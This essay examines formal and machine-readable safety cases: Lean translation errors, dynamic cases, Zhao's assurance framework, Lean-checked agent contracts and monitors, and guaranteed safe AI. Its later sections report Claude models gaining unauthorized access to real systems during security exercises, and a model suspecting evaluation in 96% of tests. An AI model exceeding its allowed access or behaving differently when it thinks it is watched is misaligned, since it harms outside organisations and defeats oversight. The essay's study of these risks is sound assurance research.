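∀y ∃x, f(y) ≤ f(x)

The statement that for every point there is some point at least as high is trivially true, because each point is as high as itself, so Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. In a pilot study, 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning in some way.

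The same mistake is easy to make about a plant. "For every alarm, there is an operator who can respond" is much weaker than "there is an operator who can respond to every alarm". If only one operator works at night, some alarms could go unanswered even though the weaker claim has been proved. Proof checking therefore tends to expose translation errors that make a formula claim too much, but to miss those that make it claim too little.

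Safety claims are also harder to translate than textbook mathematics, because no library defines "adequately safe" for a particular plant, whereas Lean's library has an exact definition of "compact". Even among the textbook statements, Zhang and colleagues found 18 of 227 that were false as written or had lost necessary context. The same models would therefore probably translate a safety case less well than they translate mathematics.

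### What cheap proofs change

Claims stated in Lean have become much easier to prove. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system has settled a question he and Andris Ambainis raised in a 2009 paper on quantum computing. The result implies that quantum computers have no dramatic advantage over ordinary ones on yes-or-no questions about random data. PSI, the company whose system found the proof, published a complete Lean formalization with its announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

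The history of this problem gives some support to Rushby's worry about invisible gaps. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* discusses an earlier proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, who withdrew it after another researcher found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof with an invalid step, however plausible it looked to experts. But every step of a research proof is hard, whereas Rushby describes safety arguments as large but simple, so the episode does not show that engineers miss the simpler errors a safety case might contain.

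A certificate that a proof is correct does not prevent readers from drawing conclusions the theorem does not support, as the response to the new proof shows. The conjecture is about polynomials, and a separate argument by Aaronson and Ambainis connects it to quantum computers. Aaronson's post now begins with a list of corrections for non-specialists, including that the result does not rule out quantum supremacy, the ability of quantum computers to outperform ordinary ones on some task. A manager who learns that a computer has proved a plant "safe" could make the same mistake, with worse consequences.

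A certificate can also affect how closely people read. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof of a theorem he had hoped to prove since 2016. Yuen had not yet had time to look at it, but presumed it was correct and mentioned that there was supposedly a Lean formalization. That presumption is reasonable for someone who knows exactly what the theorem should be. A regulator who receives several hundred formulas from a company is in a much weaker position, because any of them might differ in meaning from the sentence it replaced.

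Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes much of one burden on Graydon's list, but somebody still has to compare the formulas with the sentences. If a model mistranslated one claim in a hundred, it would make about five mistakes in a case with 500 claims, with less than a 1% chance of making none. A careful reviewer would have to check all 500 claims because nobody would know which ones were mistranslated. At five minutes each, this would take about 42 hours, which is practical for a nuclear reactor but not for every software update.

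Software can reduce this work. Two models could translate each claim independently, and a prover could test whether the two formulas are equivalent. People could then start with the claims on which the models differ. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 of them equivalent. The prover ran out of attempts on the other 70, so some of those may be equivalent too. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes. If the original sentence is ambiguous, both may choose the same wrong meaning.

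Models may also make formal arguments easier to read. A company could keep the claims in English for managers and mechanical engineers, and use the formulas only for checking. This would answer the objection that symbols exclude people, provided the two versions always match. When an engineer edits an English sentence, somebody has to update its formula, or the proof will still succeed for a claim that is no longer in the case.

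Now that translation takes little work, it is practical to search long, approved safety cases for invalid steps that reviewers missed. A model could formalize the cases, and people could check the translations and set aside the reasonable inductive steps. If researchers found serious errors, Rushby would have the evidence that was lacking in 2010. If they found almost none, long industrial cases would support Graydon's doubts, which so far rest on three short documents.

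## Machine-readable safety cases for frontier AI

Several researchers want safety cases for frontier AI in a form that software can search and update. Their main argument is about maintenance. Companies change frontier models often, and any change may mean that the tests in the safety case no longer describe the model in use. A nuclear plant, by contrast, may run for years on the same design, so its engineers can keep its safety case as a document and revise it occasionally. The maintenance argument could hold even if Graydon is right that formal fallacies are rare.

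### Why documents fall behind

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and contrasted AI with older technologies. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software once it is certified, but AI developers keep retraining their models, refreshing the data and adding tools, and they discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not learn that the model has changed. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI tools may now select or produce the evidence for a safety case, and that changes may come too fast for people to maintain the case by hand.

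The proposed remedy, a "dynamic safety case" that engineers update with data from the system in operation, predates frontier AI. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and colleagues with the first one. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI and demonstrated their system on a safety argument about cyberattacks. According to Lee and colleagues, the system revises a safety case semi-automatically by connecting its claims to live measurements called safety performance indicators.

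Suppose a safety case claims a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack because it solves fewer than 10% of a set of difficult security tasks. If a new version solves 14%, software can mark the claim for review the same day. But if the tasks no longer resemble real attacks, the model's score may stay below 10% while the danger grows.

### What developers and governments ask for

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies and governments to adopt safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then began to sketch what such cases might contain. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI describe a simple process in which the writer of a case sends it to a "red team", which looks for weaknesses and either returns it or passes it to a decision-maker. They concede that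 nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, and that they do not know which notation would work best.

OpenAI has gone further than most in saying when it wants such arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Full safety cases are an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, lists several steps:

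- Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissent report, and the training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

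A machine-readable case would make the last step easier, because software could list the runs that rely on the invalid claim. But the guidelines, as reported, do not call for one.

The standard a case must meet can also change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most serious risks, after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capability. A case that concluded that the model complies with the framework would then need review even if the model had not changed.

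Governments mostly ask for disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the European Union's code of practice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that AISI is not a regulator, and lists the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

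None of these laws or guidelines appears to require a machine-readable safety case, so a company could probably meet them with ordinary documents. For Martino Lena, the more basic problem is that developers do not have to disclose how they decided what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive, or when to stop testing. A file format could have a field for each of these decisions, but a regulator would have to make developers fill them in.

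### The Composable Assurance Framework

One of the most detailed proposals for a machine-readable AI safety case comes from Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Under Zhao's Composable Assurance Framework, the software that builds and releases an AI system also assembles its safety case. The case is a graph of "formal safety assertions", each of which has six fields. Zhao's example is about a program that recognizes images:

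| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A standard label for the claim | Robustness against one type of attack |
| Description | An explanation for people | A sentence about altered images |
| Metric | How the property was measured | Accuracy under a standard set of attacks |
| Value | The result | 0.85 |
| Evidence | A link to the test log, and a hash of the model | The log of run 12345 |
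| Context | The conditions under which the claim holds | Model design, image collection, software version |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. If anyone changes the model, its hash changes too, so software can tell that the test result belongs to a different version.

Three kinds of rule connect the assertions. Propagation rules determine what happens to an assertion when developers transform the thing it describes. For example, a dataset may carry the assertion that it contains no personal information. Training a model on the dataset creates a new risk that the model will memorize parts of it, so Zhao's rule replaces the yes-or-no assertion with a score for the model's resistance to memorization, which somebody has to measure.

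Aggregation rules combine assertions about separate parts. If two image models vote on each answer and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. But the pair can score lower than that. Out of 100 attacked images, the first model may get 80 right and the second 60, with both right on only 40. The models would then disagree on the other 60, and if the tie-breaking rule always chose the wrong answer, the pair would score 0.4.

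Dependency rules make one assertion rely on others. Zhao applies one to a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers:

valid(truthful) ⇒ verified(data accuracy) ∧ verified(retrieval)

Under the rule as written, a truthful chatbot must have accurate data and good retrieval, meaning that it usually finds the right documents. But the deployment gate, the program that decides whether to release the chatbot, applies the rule in reverse and accepts the chatbot as truthful if the data and retrieval pass their checks. This is affirming the consequent, one of the formal fallacies on Damer's list, and a proof checker would reject it.

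This small example supports Rushby, since the error is easy to miss in a tidy formula. Reversing the arrow is an easy way to make the step valid, but the resulting rule would be false, because a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport its contents.

The rules also depend on everyone using the labels in the same way. Lee and colleagues warn that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. If both teams used the same label, the software would combine their test scores without detecting the difference, which is the same problem as in the Desert Bank example.

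### The accuracy that users meet

Zhao works through a case study in which the chatbot's developers add new documents to its knowledge base. The original 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 0.95. The 2,000 new ones come from a less reliable source and have an accuracy of 0.80. The propagation rule takes an average weighted by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = (7,600 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.92

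The software attaches 0.92 to the merged collection, and references to the two assertions it came from. Zhao presents it as an advantage that nobody has to evaluate the merged collection again.

The arithmetic is correct, and 0.92 is the right answer to the question of how accurate a randomly chosen document is. But users do not choose documents at random. People may ask about the new documents precisely because they are new. Suppose that half of all questions concern them, and that each answer is as accurate as the document behind it. The accuracy that users meet is then

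0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875

More generally, if a share q of the questions concerns the new documents, the accuracy is 0.95 − 0.15q. The rule's answer of 0.92 is correct only when q is 0.2, the new documents' share of the collection. If the company required an accuracy of at least 0.90, the gate would approve the chatbot because the rule gives 0.92, but the actual accuracy would be below 0.90 whenever more than a third of users' questions concerned the new documents. The software cannot correct the figure because neither assertion has a field that records what users ask.

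Zhao's framework does have a later safeguard. After release, a monitoring service samples users' questions and checks the answers automatically. The error rate starts at 2% and rises to 5% after several weeks, probably because users have begun asking about topics the knowledge base covers poorly. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the software alerts an engineer. The rate also exceeds a second limit of 4%, so the software automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot.

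This is an improvement over a document that nobody reopens, but it depends on the automated fact-checker and works only after users have received wrong answers. Restoring the previous version may also be a poor response. If the cause is a change in users' questions, that version may answer them no better, and could do worse if its knowledge base covers fewer of the new topics.

If each answer were as accurate as the document behind it, the error rate would be at least 5%, not 2%, even if every question concerned the older documents. The figures are illustrative, but a reviewer of a real system would have to find out whether the chatbot was correcting its sources or the fact-checker was missing errors.

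### Signed judgements

For properties with no obvious score, Zhao proposes an "expert-signed attestation", a written review that an expert signs digitally. A policy could then require both a test result and a person's approval, such as a harmlessness score above 0.98 and an approved ethical review.

The attestation works much like a `good_doc` axiom in Rushby's control-system example. Both turn a judgement into a yes or no that software can use, although the software can't assess the judgement itself. The attestation adds a signature, so anyone can see who approved the review and whether somebody has altered it since. Rushby's version is more informative about the argument because the axiom states what follows from the approval. For example, `good_doc(H2_fta_doc)` implies a particular limit on the probability of H2. In Zhao's policy, "ethical review approved" only opens the gate, so a reader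 has to consult the review to learn what the expert concluded.

Frequent releases make these approvals difficult. Zhao wants the framework to suit companies that release new models weekly or even daily. If each new version cancelled the old signature, experts would have to review the system constantly and might stop reading carefully. If signatures carried over, an expert's name could stay on a model they had never examined. A company could let signatures survive minor changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are minor.

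### Keeping evidence attached to the right model

Despite these problems, a structured file can do three useful things that do not depend on anyone checking the logic.

A machine-readable safety case can link each test result to the exact version of the model that the developers tested, flag results that have gone out of date, and trace which claims are affected when something changes. Zhao's software starts from the changed item, follows the connections to everything that depends on it, and rechecks only those parts. For instance, if the developers update the chatbot's documents, the claims about retrieval and truthfulness need new checks, but a claim about the security of the login page does not.

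In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), a change to an autonomous system reopens the GSN goals it affects. Each reopened goal has a label estimating the effort needed to produce new evidence, so engineers can rerun easy automatic checks immediately and plan the reviews that take more work. In *OntoGSN* (2025), Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues turn GSN into a structured vocabulary that software can query, and demonstrate it on an argument about a language model's resistance to attacks. They warn that poorly maintained cases can create false confidence.

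Even a tiny change to a model produces a new hash, so the software may mark every test as out of date, and people must decide which results still apply. The opposite problem arises when a company uses a model hosted by another firm. The company usually has no file to hash, so if the firm changes the model without notice, the old evidence will still look current.

These are demonstrations by the tools' designers, so they do not measure how many outdated claims engineers would miss without the tools. Still, the benefit is more plausible than one from proof checking, because evidence is certain to go out of date whenever a model changes and the tests do not. A list of dependencies also leaves the argument in ordinary language, so it does not exclude readers without training in logic.

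### Contracts for AI agents, checked in Lean

Some properties of AI systems are precise enough to prove. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) deals with AI agents that test the security of websites. Such an agent needs to probe its client's site without touching anyone else's. In the paper's example, the client allows the agent to send only two kinds of request, only to the client's own web addresses, and no more than 10,000 in total. The agent may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

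David and colleagues write these limits as a formal contract. A separate program, the monitor, examines each action before it happens and allows it only if all of the following are true:

- The target is within the agreed scope.
- The contract allows this kind of action.
- The contract does not specifically forbid it.
- Enough of the budget remains.
- Any declared disclosure goes to an authorized recipient.

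They then prove, in a proof checked by Lean, that the actions that take place satisfy the contract whatever the agent attempts. The proof considers one action at a time. Before the agent has done anything, there is no violation. If the monitor blocks the next action, the record of actions doesn't change. If the monitor allows it, the action has met all five conditions, so the record still satisfies the contract. The same reasoning applies to every later action, so the proof covers records of any length.

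The argument does not depend on the agent's intentions, so it would apply equally to an agent trying to deceive its operators. This is a considerable advantage for frontier AI, because nobody can yet precisely describe how a frontier model behaves.

The guarantee instead depends on everything around the model, and David and colleagues state its limits unusually clearly. They list three obligations that Lean does not check. The monitor must receive a correct description of every relevant action. Every such action must pass through the monitor, with no way to proceed after a refusal. The description must include every disclosure that the operator wants to control. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the contract or information hidden inside permitted messages.

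Engineers could use this theorem in a safety case as evidence that the agent stayed within its contract. They would still have to show by inspection and testing that the three obligations hold in the real system. They would also have to argue that obeying the contract is enough for safety, since an agent could overload a fragile website using only permitted requests.

### Two findings about tests

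In 2026, two findings challenged premises that a safety case for an AI model might easily contain. One was about the environment in which developers test models, and the other about how models behave when they suspect they are being tested.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The instructions told Claude that it had no access to the internet, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A safety case in Rushby's style might have contained this line:

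```
good_doc(network_doc) IMPLIES isolated(test_environment)
```

If reviewers had approved the document, a prover could have validly derived the false conclusion that nothing in the test would reach a real company. The same mistake would defeat a guarantee like the one from David and colleagues, since that theorem does not cover a connection that bypasses the monitor.

Anthropic's account of the incidents also changed. In July, the company described three of them as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that Claude had acted recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs only on what Claude had said.

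The list of incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident in those missed tests. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. A safety case written in July that treated three incidents as the full set would have been flawed in the same way as a hazard analysis that omits a hazard.

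Software could have helped only after someone learned that the connection was open. If every test result had been linked to the environment that produced it, somebody could then have marked the claim of isolation as false and listed every conclusion that relied on it. The revised explanation in September could have triggered a similar review.

The second finding comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes it harder to defend the premise that the model will behave in real use as it did in the test, although the figure does not show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved better as a result.

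The confirmation measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safe model would pass a test with probability 0.99. If an unsafe model would pass with probability 0.20, passing has a weight of 0.66. If an unsafe model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and so passed with probability 0.95, the weight would fall to 0.02, but the file would contain the same test score.

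Developers could analyze only the cases in which the model gave no sign of suspicion, but if it showed suspicion in 96% of cases, a test with 1,000 cases would leave about 40. If all 1,000 cases were representative of real use and the model behaved well in every one, developers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. With only 40 usable cases, that limit would rise to about 7%. Even those 40 may not be safe to use because, as Anthropic notes, models do not always say what they are thinking.

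### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

A more ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others called this approach "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a proven bound on the probability that it does.

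Proofs are attractive because they can cover every situation in the world model, while tests cover only those that somebody tried. Proponents also expected AI to do much of the formalizing and proving, which looks much more plausible now that AI can write many software proofs.

Critics see a mismatch between the systems for which proof is practical and those that cause the most concern. Proponents tend to use closed tasks with well-understood rules to explain why the approach could work, but they argue that the world needs it because of general-purpose models that converse in ordinary language and may act almost anywhere. Critics have also complained that nobody had demonstrated a guarantee of this kind for an important safety property. Proponents answered that the proposal was new and that funded projects were under way to test it.

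Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks with general abilities. They note that engineers have long doubted whether such methods are practical even for more modest software.

Making proofs easier to produce weakens the objection about effort but does not address the other two parts. Somebody still has to define an unacceptable effect and establish that the world model leaves out nothing important. The second task is the problem of hazard completeness on a much larger scale. For example, if people who believed that Anthropic's test environment was offline had written a world model of it, they would have left out the internet.

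Critics have also asked why a system with a guarantee would need monitoring while it runs. A good answer is that the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring can reveal that it is not. But proponents who give this answer accept that the proof does not settle whether the system is safe.

The contracts from David and colleagues apply the same idea more narrowly. The proof covers only which actions the monitor will permit, so it doesn't require a model of the whole world. That makes the proof feasible, but people must still judge the consequences of permitted actions.

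### What frontier safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that most safety cases for frontier AI have faults more basic than their format. AI researchers justify their use by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. But that record is no longer a reason to expect the same results if the researchers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

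Their main complaint is that frontier AI safety cases start too late. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Frontier AI developers usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests are only one part of the safety argument for an engine. An AI developer could similarly explain what it removed from the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read.

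OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before continuing a training run would partly answer this complaint by moving the argument earlier. Zhao's framework also collects evidence during development. In the chatbot example, it confirms that training finished properly before using any performance score. But that check shows only that training went as planned, not that the plan was safe.

Another complaint is that authors sometimes connect evidence directly to a claim with no argument between them. Feakins and colleagues found this in a published template, in the support for a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found it there too. The fault is built into Zhao's six-field format, because an assertion records the property, the measurement and the log but has no field for explaining why that measurement is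 a good guide to that property. If the file records that an image model scored 0.85 against a standard set of attacks, a reader cannot tell from it whether real attackers would use similar ones. A seventh field for the explanation would be easy to add, and software could reject an assertion that left it blank, but people would still have to judge the explanation.

Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Some authors consider only catastrophes, which one paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Training a model towards the wrong goal is a recognized hazard, but it is unclear whether such a definition would include it before it caused that much harm. In other industries, engineers decide which hazards to consider first, then record in a hazard log what they did about each one and who accepted the remaining risk.

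Their own sample GSN argument shows how hard this is. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, which it supports by examining two hazardous events: the system helping with weapons of mass destruction, and the system deceiving its developers about its aims. They intend it only as an illustration. A complete argument would also need to claim that no other event could lead to catastrophe, and it is unclear what evidence could support that claim.

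A machine-readable case could at least connect the top claim to the hazard log, so that software would flag any recorded hazard the argument did not address. The company would still have to act on the warning. The team that produced the Nimrod safety case also had a list of hazards and left 40% of them open.
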